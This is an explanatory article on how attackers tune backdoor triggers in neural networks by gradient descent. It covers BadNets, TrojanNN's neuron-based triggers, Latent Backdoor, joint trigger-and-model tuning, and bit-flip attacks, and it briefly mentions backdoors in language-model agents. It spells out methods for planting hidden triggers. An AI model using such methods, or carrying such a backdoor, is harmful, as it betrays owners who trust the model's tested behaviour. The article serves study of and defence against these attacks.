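# Gradient-guided trigger adaptation in backdoor attacks on neural networks

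## What is a backdoor trigger, and why tune it?

A backdoor is behaviour hidden in a trained neural network that appears only when the input carries a trigger, a pattern or transformation that an attacker has chosen. On other inputs, the network works as its owner expects. In an image classifier, the trigger may be a small patch of pixels that makes the network assign a wrong label, called the target class. In the simplest attacks, the attacker picks the patch in advance, more or less arbitrarily. In trigger tuning, also called trigger adaptation, the attacker instead computes adjustments to the pattern, step by step, until it suits a given model.

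Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, developed the basic attack with a fixed patch. They picked training images at random, added copies with the patch stamped on, gave the copies the label they wanted, and trained the network on the mixture. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, one version of the patch was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the original images. They ran this attack for all 90 pairs of a true digit and a false one, and it failed on at most 0.09% of stamped images. Error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than for a network trained only on clean images, so a user who tested the backdoored network on clean images would have had no reason to reject it.

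The same method worked on photographs of US traffic signs. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. The backdoored networks labelled between 90.3% and 94.2% of stop signs with a trigger as speed-limit signs. Average accuracy on clean signs was 90.0% for the network without a backdoor and between 87.1% and 90.2% for the backdoored ones. Gu and colleagues then photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it stuck on it, and a backdoored network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

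Those results are from 2017, but researchers still use the attack as a test case. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) studied four attacks, including this one. They found that after a defence had disabled the original trigger, other patterns could still set off a backdoor more than 90% of the time.

The BadNets recipe doesn't depend on the network. The attacker could choose the patch before the network exists, and training alone then makes the network respond to it.

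### The gradient with respect to the input

A network is a chain of layers, and each layer consists of neurons, units that each output one number, the activation. Gu and colleagues write the activations of layer $i$ as

$$a_i = \phi(w_i\,a_{i-1} + b_i),$$

where $a_0 = x$ is the input, training sets the weights $w_i$ and biases $b_i$, and $\phi$ is a simple non-linear function applied to each entry. A last step turns the final activations into one probability per class. The activations at any chosen internal layer form a vector, and the space of such vectors is the feature space at that layer. Everything before the layer then acts as a feature extractor, and everything after it as a classifier that works on features.

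A loss function $\ell$ measures how far the network's output is from a desired label, and is small when the network gives that label a high probability. The gradient of the loss lists the rate at which the loss changes with each quantity that can vary. Ordinary training keeps the image $x$ and its true label $y$ fixed and moves the weights and biases, written together as $\theta$, a small step against the gradient $\nabla_\theta\,\ell(f_\theta(x), y)$.

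Trigger tuning exchanges the roles. The attacker holds $\theta$ still, treats the pixels as the quantities to vary, puts the target class $t$ in place of the true label, and steps downhill with step size $s$:

$$x \leftarrow x - s\,\nabla_x\,\ell(f_\theta(x), t).$$

The network stays fixed while the image changes in the direction that lowers the loss fastest for small steps. This is possible because activations depend on the pixels. For a single neuron with activation $\phi(w\cdot x + b)$, a small increase in pixel $j$ changes the activation at a rate proportional to the weight $w_j$. In a deep network, the chain rule multiplies such rates layer by layer, from the output back to the pixels. An attacker can use the same method to change the activation of a chosen neuron instead of the loss, which is how TrojanNN, an early tuned attack, gets its pattern.

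In the backdoored networks that Gu and colleagues examined, training had built detectors for an arbitrary pattern. The digit networks had first-layer filters that appeared to recognise only the patch, and the sign network had three groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer that were active only when the trigger was present. A tuned trigger is a pattern to which existing neurons already respond, so training has less to build.

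### The trigger as a mixture

For a patch or an overlay, the triggered input is a mix of image and pattern inside a mask:

$$x \oplus r = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot\big[\alpha x + (1-\alpha)\,p\big].$$

Here $r$ is the whole trigger, $p$ is the pattern, and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The mask $m$ is 1 where the trigger may change the image and 0 elsewhere. The transparency $\alpha$ runs from 0, where the pattern fully replaces the image inside the mask, to 1, where the pattern is invisible. For example, a white pattern of value 1 changes a dark pixel of value 0.2 to 1 when $\alpha = 0$, but only to 0.36 when $\alpha = 0.8$.

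The literature is inconsistent about the direction of $\alpha$. *TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, prints the mixture the other way round. In its formula, the image stays the same where the mask is 1, and $\alpha$ multiplies the pattern, so $\alpha = 0$ would leave the whole image unchanged. Its experiments follow the opposite reading, which agrees with the formula above. They treat 0.3 as more transparent than 0 and include working one-pixel triggers at $\alpha = 0$, which could not work if the pattern had vanished. When Abad and colleagues describe blended triggers, they also use $\alpha$ for the share of the pattern, as in *TrojanZoo*'s printed formula, so a small $\alpha$ there means a faint trigger.

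The mixture formula also shows how tuning works under these limits. Write $x'$ for the triggered input. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the pattern is

$$\nabla_p\,\ell = (1-\alpha)\,m\odot\nabla_{x'}\,\ell.$$

It is zero outside the mask. Inside the mask, it shrinks as the trigger grows fainter, and so does the trigger's whole effect. At $\alpha = 0.8$, the pattern can shift a pixel by at most a fifth of the full range. An opaque patch can be arbitrary, as the Post-it was, but the choice of pattern matters much more for a faint trigger, which can make only small changes. This is the main practical reason to tune the trigger, and in the TrojanZoo experiments tuning helped most when the trigger was faint.

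Some triggers don't fit the formula because they warp the image instead of adding a pattern to it. Abad and colleagues therefore define a trigger more generally, as a function that moves an input only a small distance and, with high probability, makes the model output the target class.

### What the attacker minimises

An attacker wants two things from one set of weights, and Pang and colleagues, in *TrojanZoo*, put both into a single objective:

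$$\min_{r\in\mathcal{R},\,\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,\ell(f_\theta(x\oplus r),\,t) + \lambda\,\ell(f_\theta(x),\,y)\,\big].$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the training data. The first term is the loss on triggered inputs, with the target class as the label. The second is the ordinary loss on clean inputs, weighted by $\lambda$. $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of permitted triggers, for instance those with a given mask and transparency.

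Each of the two terms has a corresponding measurement. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class. Clean accuracy is the accuracy on inputs without a trigger, and it is usually the only figure that the victim can check. An ASR needs a baseline because even a trigger that does nothing can score above zero. If the test includes images that already belong to the target class, an accurate model with ten equally common classes will give such a trigger an ASR of about 10%. High ASR and high clean accuracy compete to some extent. When Gu and colleagues raised the share of stamped images in the digit training set, errors on stamped images fell and errors on clean images rose.

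Attacks differ in how much of this minimisation they carry out. With a fixed trigger $r$, as in BadNets, training adjusts only $\theta$. With a partly tuned trigger, as in TrojanNN, the attacker sets a mask by hand, adjusts the pattern against an existing model with frozen weights, then freezes the pattern and trains the backdoor into the model. This training moves the weights away from those used to compute the pattern, so the two no longer match. With a jointly tuned trigger, the attacker avoids this mismatch by updating the pattern and weights together, so each change to the pattern takes account of the current weights. Pang, Ji and colleagues (2019) argued for joint tuning in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, claiming that earlier attacks' ad hoc solutions produced worse triggers, worse models or both.

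### Triggers and adversarial examples

Stepping an image downhill towards a wrong label is older than trigger tuning. It is a standard way to make an adversarial example, an input altered slightly so that an ordinary, unaltered model gets it wrong. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, print it in untargeted form, where each step raises the loss on the true label. To aim at a target class, the attacker lowers the loss on that class instead, so the sign flips:

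$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(k)} - s\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x^{(k)}),\,t\big)\Big).$$

Each step moves every pixel by the same amount $s$, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. The projection $\Pi$ then brings any pixel that differs from the original image by more than a set limit back within that limit. A few dozen steps are often enough. Mądry and colleagues started the untargeted version from 100,000 random points around a single image and found that the final losses clustered tightly, so the method does not depend much on the starting point.

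Tuning a trigger uses the same step as PGD, but PGD usually finds one perturbation for one image, whereas a trigger is one pattern that has to work on nearly all images. The attacker therefore averages the gradient over many images. The larger difference is that a backdoor attack changes the model. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) explains that adversarial examples exploit the boundaries between a model's classes, while backdoor attacks shift those boundaries.

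They also object that a backdoor with a pixel pattern is strictly weaker than an adversarial example, because the attacker must corrupt the training and later alter the input as well, when altering the input alone would be enough. That is right for an attacker who can compute a fresh perturbation for each input, but it is less convincing when the input is a road sign and the attacker has only a sticker. Some single patterns fool an unaltered model on many images, but the attacker has to accept whatever pattern the model is already weak to. A backdoor lets the attacker shape the weakness too. The TrojanZoo experiments suggest that this makes a large difference, since one pixel was often enough on backdoored models and not on clean ones.

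In a backdoored model, the distinction between a trigger and an adversarial perturbation is less clear. Abad and colleagues ran targeted PGD towards the backdoor's target class and found patterns that differed from the original trigger but moved the model's features in much the same direction.

### What the attacker can reach

Gradient-guided trigger tuning requires a model to compute gradients through. Whether the attacker has one depends on which stage of the model's development they attack.

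An attacker who only poisons data has the least access, for example one who publishes a doctored dataset that a victim later downloads and trains on. Vassilev, in a presentation published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, said that poisoning about 0.001% of the data can induce failures in generative AI systems. Because the victim's model does not yet exist when the dataset is published, the attacker has to compute gradients on a substitute model and hope that a trigger tuned on it will also work on the victim's. Mądry and colleagues tested this kind of transfer for adversarial examples, on networks they had trained to resist attack. Their digit-recognition network kept more than 95% accuracy against perturbations transferred from other models, compared with 89% under direct attack. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the figures were 64% and 46% respectively.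 Attacks were therefore less effective after transfer, at least for adversarial examples. A poisoner has one offsetting advantage, which is that the victim's own training teaches the model the trigger.

In the outsourcing case in *BadNets*, the attacker runs the training. The user specifies the architecture, hands over the data and accepts the returned weights if they reach an agreed accuracy on held-out images. The attacker has the weights at every training step, so they can compute gradients directly, and they can change the loss at will. Joint tuning works in this setting without adjustment.

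Someone who alters a published model, or uploads a doctored one, can also compute gradients directly, but the victim may later change the model. Gu and colleagues tested this case by retraining the later, fully connected layers of their backdoored US sign network on clean Swedish signs. The retrained network scored 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on stamped ones, while the same stamp lowered the accuracy of a network without the backdoor by only 2.5 points. When they multiplied the input weights of the three trigger-sensitive groups of neurons by 20 before retraining, accuracy fell to 45.1% on stamped images and 68.3% on clean ones. If the victim adds a classifier that the attacker has never seen, the attacker again needs a stand-in, but only for that classifier. In *TrojanZoo*, Pang and colleagues describe an alternative that measures the loss in feature space, as the distance between the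 features of a triggered input and the average features of the target class.

Federated learning offers a fourth way in. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, designed it for data that should stay on people's phones. Training runs in rounds. The server picks a random fraction of the devices, called clients, and sends them the current global model. Each client trains it on local data and returns an update, and the server averages the results, giving more weight to clients with more data:

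$$\theta_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\theta^k_{t+1},$$

where client $k$ holds $n_k$ of the $n$ examples and returns the weights $\theta^k_{t+1}$. The raw data never leave the device.

A malicious client therefore receives the full weights whenever the server selects it, and can compute gradients through them directly. According to Bagdasaryan and colleagues, it also controls its own data and training procedure, can modify its weights before submitting them, and can change tactics from round to round. It cannot control the averaging or the honest clients, whose updates dilute its own. To overcome this dilution, Bagdasaryan and colleagues scaled up the malicious update until it replaced the global model. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, they needed only 8 compromised participants to reach 50% accuracy on the backdoor task, compared with 400 when they only poisoned the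 data. However, the client's gradients are exact only for the model it has just received, and by the next round the server has changed that model by averaging in other clients' updates.

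## How is a trigger computed from chosen neurons?

TrojanNN computes its trigger from a hidden neuron of an already trained model. The attacker picks the neuron, uses gradients to search for a pattern that drives its activation very high, and then retrains the model so that high activation of that neuron leads to the target class. *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2018) designed the attack for someone who downloads a published model, alters it and republishes it. This attacker has all the weights but none of the training data, which people who share models usually keep private.

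Liu and colleagues' main test case was VGG-Face, a public network that identifies the person in a photograph from among 2,622 people. They wanted it to output one particular person's identity whenever the trigger was present. They argued that an arbitrary logo would be a poor trigger because it affects most neurons slightly and none strongly. Training would have to enlarge many weights to make those small effects produce the target class, which would be hard to do without changing the model's answers on clean images. A pattern that already strongly excites one neuron avoids this problem.

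### From mask to pattern

The attacker first draws the mask $m$, such as a square or the outline of a company logo. Its shape and position stay fixed for the rest of the attack.

The next step is to choose the neuron. Liu and colleagues noticed that for some neurons the gradient search made little progress even after a very large number of steps, and that these neurons had unusually small weights to and from the neighbouring layers. They therefore take the neuron with the largest sum of absolute incoming weights:

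$$n^* = \arg\max_n \sum_j |w_{j,n}|.$$

Here $w_{j,n}$ is the weight from neuron $j$ in the preceding layer to neuron $n$. Liu and colleagues considered adding up weights across several layers, but in their experience one layer was enough. The rule needs no data, which suits this attacker. Their overview describes the chosen neuron as one with a strong connection to the trigger region, but the formula has no term for the region.

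The attacker then computes the pattern. Write $a_{n}(x)$ for the activation of neuron $n$ on input $x$, and $v$ for a high value that the attacker would like it to reach. The cost is the squared gap between the two, summed if there are several chosen neurons:

$$C(x) = \sum_k \big(v_k - a_{n_k}(x)\big)^2.$$

The search begins with random values inside the mask and zeros everywhere else, and repeats the step

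$$x \leftarrow x - s\,\big(m\odot\nabla_x C(x)\big).$$

The weights stay fixed, and multiplying the gradient by the mask keeps every pixel outside the mask unchanged. The search ends when the loss falls below a threshold or the steps run out, and the target activation may well be unattainable. In one illustration, Liu and colleagues set a target of 100 and raised the activation from 0.1 to 10, which they judged large enough.

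These formulas don't use the target class, which only matters once retraining begins. The attacker could therefore compute the trigger first and choose the class later.

### A worked example

Suppose the mask covers two pixels, $p_1$ and $p_2$, which both start at 0.5, and the chosen neuron computes $a = 2p_1 - p_2$. The target value is 2 and the step size is 0.05. The cost is $(2-a)^2$, and its gradient is

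$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial p_1} = -4(2-a), \qquad \frac{\partial C}{\partial p_2} = 2(2-a).$$

The activation starts at 0.5, which leaves a gap of 1.5, so the gradient is $(-6, 3)$. The first step raises $p_1$ by 0.3 and lowers $p_2$ by 0.15.

| Step | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | Activation | Gap to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.35 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.275 | 1.625 | 0.375 |
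| 3 | 1 (clipped) | 0.2375 | 1.7625 | 0.2375 |
| 4 | 1 (clipped) | 0.21375 | 1.78625 | 0.21375 |

For a linear neuron with weights $w$, each step multiplies the gap by $1 - 2s\lVert w\rVert^2$. Here that factor is $1 - 2 \times 0.05 \times (4+1) = 0.5$, so the gap halves with every step at first. The third step would take $p_1$ to 1.025, above the maximum pixel value of 1, so the attacker clips it to 1. After that, only changes to $p_2$ can reduce the gap, so the factor becomes $1 - 2 \times 0.05 \times 1 = 0.9$ and the gap shrinks by 10% per step.

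The same arithmetic shows why weakly connected neurons are hard to activate. If the weights were 0.2 and −0.1, each step would close only 0.5% of the gap, and no values for the two pixels could raise the activation above 0.2.

If we add a third pixel $p_3$ outside the mask, starting at 0, and the neuron computes $a = 2p_1 - p_2 + 3p_3$, the first gradient is $(-6, 3, -9)$. Without the mask, the search would move $p_3$ the most, by 0.45. The mask $(1, 1, 0)$ turns the gradient into $(-6, 3, 0)$, so $p_3$ stays at 0 and the other two move as before.

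When the attacker stamps the pattern on a photograph, $p_3$ takes the photograph's value at that position. In this linear neuron, the photograph's contribution adds to the trigger's. In a deep network the two interact, and TrojanNN tunes its pattern against a blank background without averaging over real images. The activation reached in the search is therefore only a guide to the trigger's effect on a face.

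### Retraining without the training data

With the pattern fixed, the attacker retrains the layers between the chosen neuron and the output. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a diagram in which the weight from the neuron to the target class rises from 0.5 to 1. Other weights into the target class shrink to compensate, so that ordinary faces do not get the attacker's label. The layers before the neuron keep their weights, so the trigger excites the neuron just as strongly after retraining. The mismatch from a partly tuned trigger therefore affects only the later layers.

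Retraining needs stamped images labeled as the target class, and clean images with correct labels to preserve the model's other abilities. Liu and colleagues lacked the original training data, so they first tried photographs of other people, from a public collection called Labeled Faces in the Wild. They stamped these photographs and trained the model on them with incremental learning, which teaches a model new data while changing its old weights only slightly. The retrained model gave the target class for 99% of stamped images from that collection, but for only 36% of stamped images of people it was originally trained to recognize. Its accuracy on clean images fell by 4.5 points to 73.5%. The researchers concluded that small weight changes could not outweigh the model's existing response to those people's faces.

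Their solution was to rebuild a training set from the model itself. For each person the model can name, they start from an average of many public face images and run a similar gradient search, this time to push that person's output towards 1. The whole image may change, and the notes to the code that Liu and colleagues released tell the user to switch the gradient mask off for this job. After each step they smooth the image $x$ by replacing it with the image $y$ that solves

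$$\min_y\; \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_n (x_n - y_n)^2 + \lambda V(y),$$

where $V$ adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the smoothing. The concern was that retraining would otherwise treat speckle as a meaningful feature. In their example, smoothing raised clean accuracy from 69.7% to 71.4% and left the ASR at about 98.5%.

Most of the rebuilt images look nothing like the people they represent, but Liu and colleagues report that models trained on them reach accuracy comparable to that of models trained on the originals. For retraining, each image needs to produce the same model output as a real photograph would. Each image enters the retraining set twice, once clean with its own label and once stamped with the trigger and labeled as the target class.

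Rebuilding the data takes far longer than computing the trigger. According to the conference slides by Liu and colleagues, computing the face model's trigger on a laptop without a graphics processor took 12.7 minutes, retraining took 218 minutes, and generating the substitute images took 5,000 minutes, or about three and a half days.

### How much the choice of neuron matters

Liu and colleagues varied one part of the attack at a time on the face model. They measured the attack success rate on faces of people the model was trained to recognise and, separately, on other people's faces from the Labeled Faces in the Wild dataset. The unaltered model's accuracy on clean images was about 78%.

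| Variant | Clean accuracy | ASR, known people | ASR, strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron with the largest weight sum | 71.7% | 91.6% | 100% |
| Random neuron | 57.3% | 47.4% | 99.7% |
| Inner neuron | 78.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Output neuron | 78.0% | 18.7% | 39.7% |
| One neuron | 71.7% | 86.8% | 100% |
| Two neurons | 71.5% | 81.3% | 100% |
| All neurons in the layer | 62.2% | 53.4% | 100% |

The selected neuron beat the random one by a wide margin on known people, in both ASR and clean accuracy. However, the search had raised the selected neuron's activation from 0 to 107 and left the random neuron's at 0, so the experiment compares a neuron the trigger could activate with one it could not. This supports avoiding unresponsive neurons, the rule's original purpose, but it doesn't show that the neuron with the largest weight sum is better than other responsive neurons. On strangers the random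 neuron did almost as well, presumably because the model had no strong competing output for them.

The 91.6% may also be a copying error. The one-neuron attack in the same paper has the same clean accuracy, but its ASR is 86.8%, and 91.6% is its accuracy on clean photographs of strangers. If the correct figure is 86.8%, the selected neuron's lead would be 39 points instead of 44.

The attack usually fails when the trigger is computed from the output neuron, even though that neuron represents the target class directly and would be the natural choice for an adversarial pattern. Liu and colleagues give two reasons. The pixels in the mask may influence the output too weakly for any pattern to excite it, and no layers remain after the output for the attacker to retrain. Their figures favour the second reason. The computed pattern excited the output neuron to 0.987 out of a possible 1, but rarely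 produced the target class when stamped on a known face. Clean accuracy matched the unaltered model's, as it would without retraining. If so, the 18.7% success rate is roughly what a tuned patch achieves against this model with no backdoor, and the 81-point gap measures the combined effect of retraining and the choice of neuron.

Exciting more neurons made the attack less effective. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the neurons that are hard to excite, which an attacker who targets the whole layer can't avoid. Conflicts between neurons could add to the problem. In the worked example, suppose the attacker also wanted a value of 2 from a second neuron that computes $p_2 - 2p_1$. Its activation is always the negative of the first one's, so the summed cost is $(2-a)^2 + (2+a)^2 = 8 + 2a^2$. This is lowest when both activations are 0, so the search would settle on a pattern that excites neither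 neuron.

This result has the broadest support of the three. In a 2017 technical report with the same title, Liu and colleagues also give figures for other models. When they went from one neuron to two and then to all, ASR fell from 98.4% to 98.0% and 86.1% on a model that estimates age, and from 76.6% to 71.7% and 61.5% on one that judges whether a sentence is positive. The sentence model has only two labels, so a trigger with no effect would score about 50% if half the sentences were positive. ASR stayed at 100% on a speech-recognition model, which they attributed to its smaller size and to most of its neurons being easy to excite. The other two comparisons, with a random neuron and with an output neuron, are reported only as single examples on the face model, with no repeated runs to show how much the results vary between neurons.

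Liu and colleagues got the best results from layers in the middle of the range they tried. A neuron in an early convolutional layer depends on only a small part of the image, so most of the trigger has no effect on it. Choosing earlier layers also made retraining much slower. A neuron close to the output leaves few weights to retrain, which biases the model. For the face model they chose the layer FC6, which is in the middle of the layers they tested but comes after all the convolutional layers.

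### The parts the attacker sets by hand

The mask mattered almost as much as the neuron. With one neuron and a mask covering 7% of the image, a square trigger reached an ASR of 86.8% on known people, the outline of a logo 95.5%, and a watermark spread across the whole picture 59.1%. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to pooling, which passes on only the largest value in each small region and so is more likely to drop the effects of a thin, scattered pattern than those of a compact one.

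Trigger size also affected the results. When the trigger covered 4% of the image, ASR was 71.5% and clean accuracy only 55.2%. At 10%, ASR reached 100% and clean accuracy was no lower than the unaltered model's. With a larger patch, the search can adjust more pixels and the model can more easily learn to distinguish triggered images during retraining, but people are more likely to notice the patch.

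ASR fell steadily as the trigger became more transparent. It was 98.8% for an opaque square, 86.8% at a transparency of 0.3, 59.2% at 0.5 and 36.2% at 0.7, while clean accuracy stayed at about 72%. TrojanNN's cost function has no term for transparency, so the search optimizes the pattern at full opacity and the attacker makes it transparent afterward.

Liu and colleagues list the logo trigger that reached 95.5% in their main result as 70% transparent, but 70% is probably its opacity, another case of the confusion over $\alpha$ in this literature. A square that was 70% transparent reached only 36.2%. The square they compared with the logo had the same clean accuracy, and the same ASR on both known people and strangers, as the square with a transparency of 0.3.

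### Why starting from a logo failed

An attacker might prefer to choose the trigger first and then find neurons that respond to it, because a real company logo looks more natural than a computed patch of coloured noise. Liu and colleagues tried this, assuming the attacker had obtained some of the training images. They stamped an arbitrary logo on these images and looked for neurons whose activation changed by more than a threshold on most of them. Then they increased the weights from those neurons to the classification output. The resulting face model scored 65% on clean images and 64% on stamped ones.

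Many neurons responded to the logo, but none had a strong causal link to it, so strengthening their connections also strengthened the model's response to everything else that activates them. Searching for hidden factors behind the activations, instead of for individual neurons, worked no better.

They also tried to avoid full retraining by extrapolating the weights. They trained backdoored models on growing subsets of the partial data, fitted a curve to how the weights changed, and predicted the weights that the full dataset would have produced. An exponential curve did best, with 64% on clean images and 68% on stamped ones. They concluded that simple regression can't capture how weights depend on the amount of training data.

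Despite these failures, arbitrary triggers can work. The fixed patches in BadNets worked well, but Gu and colleagues had the real training data and could change every layer. *TBT* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) reran BadNets and TrojanNN on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. The fixed patch had the higher ASR, 99.8% against 93.7%, but it changed about 11 million weights, while TrojanNN changed 5,120. Computing the trigger from a neuron mainly lets an attacker succeed with less data and fewer changes to the model.

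### Later ways of choosing the neuron

Researchers who built on TrojanNN kept the idea of exciting chosen neurons and mostly replaced the selection rule. Rakin and colleagues wanted to insert a backdoor into a model that was already running, by flipping bits in the computer's memory, and so could afford to change very few weights. They ranked the neurons in the last hidden layer by how strongly the loss depends on their connection to the target class $t$:

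$$\text{score}_j = \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{t,j}}\right|.$$

Here $W_{t,j}$ is the weight from neuron $j$ to the target class. They computed the trigger by minimising the same squared gap as TrojanNN, with a target value of 10 for every chosen neuron. They then adjusted the weights they had identified.

Using more neurons helped in this attack. On CIFAR-10, changing 188 weights instead of 10 raised ASR from 79.7% to 95.6% and clean accuracy from 79.5% to 89.2%. This looks like the reverse of what Liu and colleagues found, but the experiments differ. Each extra neuron gave Rakin and colleagues another weight to adjust, so the improvement may come from changing more weights rather than from the trigger. Their neurons also had a measured connection to the target class, whereas an attacker who uses a whole layer includes the useless neurons too.

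The position of the mask affected ASR even when the neurons were chosen for the target class. For one target class, moving the patch from the bottom right corner to the top left raised ASR from 80.8% to 96.4%. Rakin and colleagues suggest that the important features of different classes are in different parts of the image.

Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2023), in *Evil from Within*, objected that the weight-sum rule ignores both the trigger and the rest of the model. The worked example shows the problem. A neuron that computes $0.1p_1 + 0.1p_2 + 9p_3$ has a weight sum of 9.2, compared with 6 for the neuron used above, so TrojanNN would prefer it. But the two pixels inside the mask can change its activation by at most 0.2. Warnecke and colleagues instead place the trigger on an empty image and add up how strongly each of its pixels $t_i$ affects the neuron:

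$$\text{score}_n = \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial a_n}{\partial t_i}\right|.$$

By this measure, the original neuron scores 3 and the new one scores 0.2. In a deep network, the gradient also depends on every layer between the pixels and the neuron, while the weight sum covers only the last of those layers.

Warnecke and colleagues' attack hides the altered weights in a hardware chip with little memory, so they counted how many weights had to change to reach an ASR of 90%. On a traffic-sign model with a trigger covering 2.25% of the image, TrojanNN needed 1,092 changes, while their method needed 80 with one kind of penalty on changes and 202 with another. On the face model that Liu and colleagues had attacked, the first penalty reduced the number from 180 to 5, but the second raised it to 341. The penalty clearly accounts for much of the difference. Warnecke and colleagues changed the penalty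 and the selection rule together, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the better choice of neuron contributed.

Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, needed to flip only one bit of one weight, with no retraining. Their attack reached an average ASR of 99.6% across four image datasets and lowered clean accuracy by an average of 0.06%. They first look for a weight that one flip would make much larger without ruining the model. Then they compute a trigger that amplifies the input to that weight, with a second term in the objective to keep the pattern faint. In their slides, they explain that earlier bit-flip attacks that chose the trigger first risked it not activating the modified weight. Liu and colleagues had a similar problem with their logo, and the solution is again to choose the internal target before the pattern.

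A neuron that responds well to the trigger may still be a poor choice if the model needs it for ordinary inputs. Pang and colleagues describe TrojanNN as exciting neurons that clean inputs rarely activate, but the 2018 rule uses only weights and doesn't test whether clean inputs activate the chosen neurons. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), on backdoors in AI agents built from language models, selects neurons by how their removal affects the model on clean text. Its method starts with the 256 neurons that have the lowest write norm, a simple score, and picks from them one at a time, each time adding the neuron whose removal, together with those already picked, changes the model's next-word probabilities least. In two models, one with 27 billion parameters, switching off 128 neurons chosen this way changed those probabilities very little on average, and much less than switching off the 128 with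 the lowest write norms.

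## How are the trigger and the model tuned together?

TrojanNN's trigger targets one or a few neurons. An attacker can instead target the whole activation vector of an internal layer, adjusting the trigger until triggered inputs produce roughly the same vector as real examples of the target class. The later layers then give both kinds of input the same label, whatever those layers' weights are.

### Matching the target class's features

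In *Regula Sub-rosa*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) used this idea to build an attack called Latent Backdoor. It exploits transfer learning, in which a victim copies all but the last layer of a large downloaded "teacher" model into a "student" model, adds an output layer for their own classes, and trains only the later layers. The attacker controls the teacher and needs no access to the student's data or training. The teacher doesn't have to recognise the target class, so a backdoor in a model that recognises celebrities could target an employee of a company that later adapts the model to its own staff.

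The attacker collects some images of the target class, at most 50 in the main experiments, and a larger set of other images. They give the teacher a temporary output layer that includes the target class and retrain it. Then they choose an internal layer $K$ and a mask, and tune the pattern. Write $F_\theta(x)$ for the activation vector at layer $K$ and $X_t$ for the images of the target class. The trigger loss is

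$$\min_r \sum_{x}\;\sum_{x_t\in X_t}\big\lVert F_\theta(x\oplus r)-F_\theta(x_t)\big\rVert^2.$$

Because the error is squared, this objective differs only by a constant and a scale factor from one that moves the triggered inputs towards $\varphi$, the average vector of the target images. The two therefore have the same solution.

A pattern inside a small mask can't close the whole gap, so the attacker freezes it and trains the weights to close the rest:

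$$J(\theta)=\ell(f_\theta(x),y)+\lambda\,\big\lVert F_\theta(x\oplus r)-\varphi\big\rVert^2.$$

The first term preserves ordinary accuracy, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second. Finally, the attacker restores the original output layer, which removes the target class from the visible model, and publishes the teacher with advice to freeze at least the first $K$ layers. If a victim's student includes the target class, the victim's training connects $\varphi$ to that label, which completes the backdoor.

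In the 2019 experiments, the attack success rate (ASR) on student models was 96.6% for handwritten digits and 100% for traffic signs, faces and irises. The backdoor lowered clean accuracy on faces from 97.4% to 91.8%, but had little effect on clean accuracy in the other tasks. With only one image of the target class, average ASR ranged from 46.6% on digits to 92.4% on faces.

Yao and colleagues had to tune the trigger before training the weights. When they tried 100 random patterns on the traffic-sign task, the attack success rate stayed below 20%. They say a tuned pattern gives the weight training a starting point from which it can converge. Convergence also limited their choice of layer, because early convolutional layers can have very large activation vectors (about 25,000 values in the face model) that training often failed to match.

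### Alternating between trigger and weights

Latent Backdoor only partly tunes its trigger. The joint tuning that Pang and colleagues argued for in *A Tale of Evil Twins* is a method they call Input-Model Co-optimization (IMC). Its objective adds a price for changing the input and a price for changing the model to the attack loss:

$$\min_{r,\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\ell(f_\theta(x\oplus r),t)\big]+\lambda\,\ell_f(r)+\nu\,\ell_s(\theta).$$

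The fidelity loss $\ell_f$ measures how much the trigger changes the image. In the backdoor version it is usually the sum of the mask's entries, so the attacker can tune the mask as well as the pattern. The specificity loss $\ell_s$ measures the damage to the model's behaviour on clean inputs. Solving for $r$ and $\theta$ at once is hard because the best value of each depends on the other, so the procedure alternates:

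1. Start from a clean model and a pattern computed by TrojanNN.
2. Hold the weights still and take gradient steps on the trigger to lower the first two terms.
3. Hold the trigger still and retrain the weights on a mixture of clean and triggered images, to lower the first and third terms.
4. Repeat until neither changes much.

In a simpler version with a single target image, the procedure usually converged in fewer than 20 rounds. If the trigger and the model converge at different speeds, the attacker can take several steps on one for each step on the other.

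The weight step holds the trigger constant, even though changing the weights changes which trigger is best. Pang and colleagues prove that this is valid when the trigger already minimizes the loss for the current weights. At that minimum, a small shift in the trigger has no first-order effect on the loss, so the weights' direct effect is enough to find a downhill direction. In practice the attacker takes only a limited number of trigger steps, so the argument holds approximately.

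Tuning the trigger and tuning the model each make the other easier. Suppose one triggered pixel $p$ influences the target class through one weight $w$, so the trigger contributes $wp$, and the attack needs a contribution of 1. If both start at 0.5, the contribution is 0.25. With $p$ fixed, $w$ would have to rise by 1.5, to 2. With $w$ fixed, $p$ would also have to reach 2, which is above the maximum pixel value of 1. But if the attacker first raises $p$ to 1, $w$ only has to rise by 0.5, to 1. The gradient of the contribution is $p$ with respect to $w$ and $w$ with respect to $p$, so raising either one makes the next step on the other more effective.

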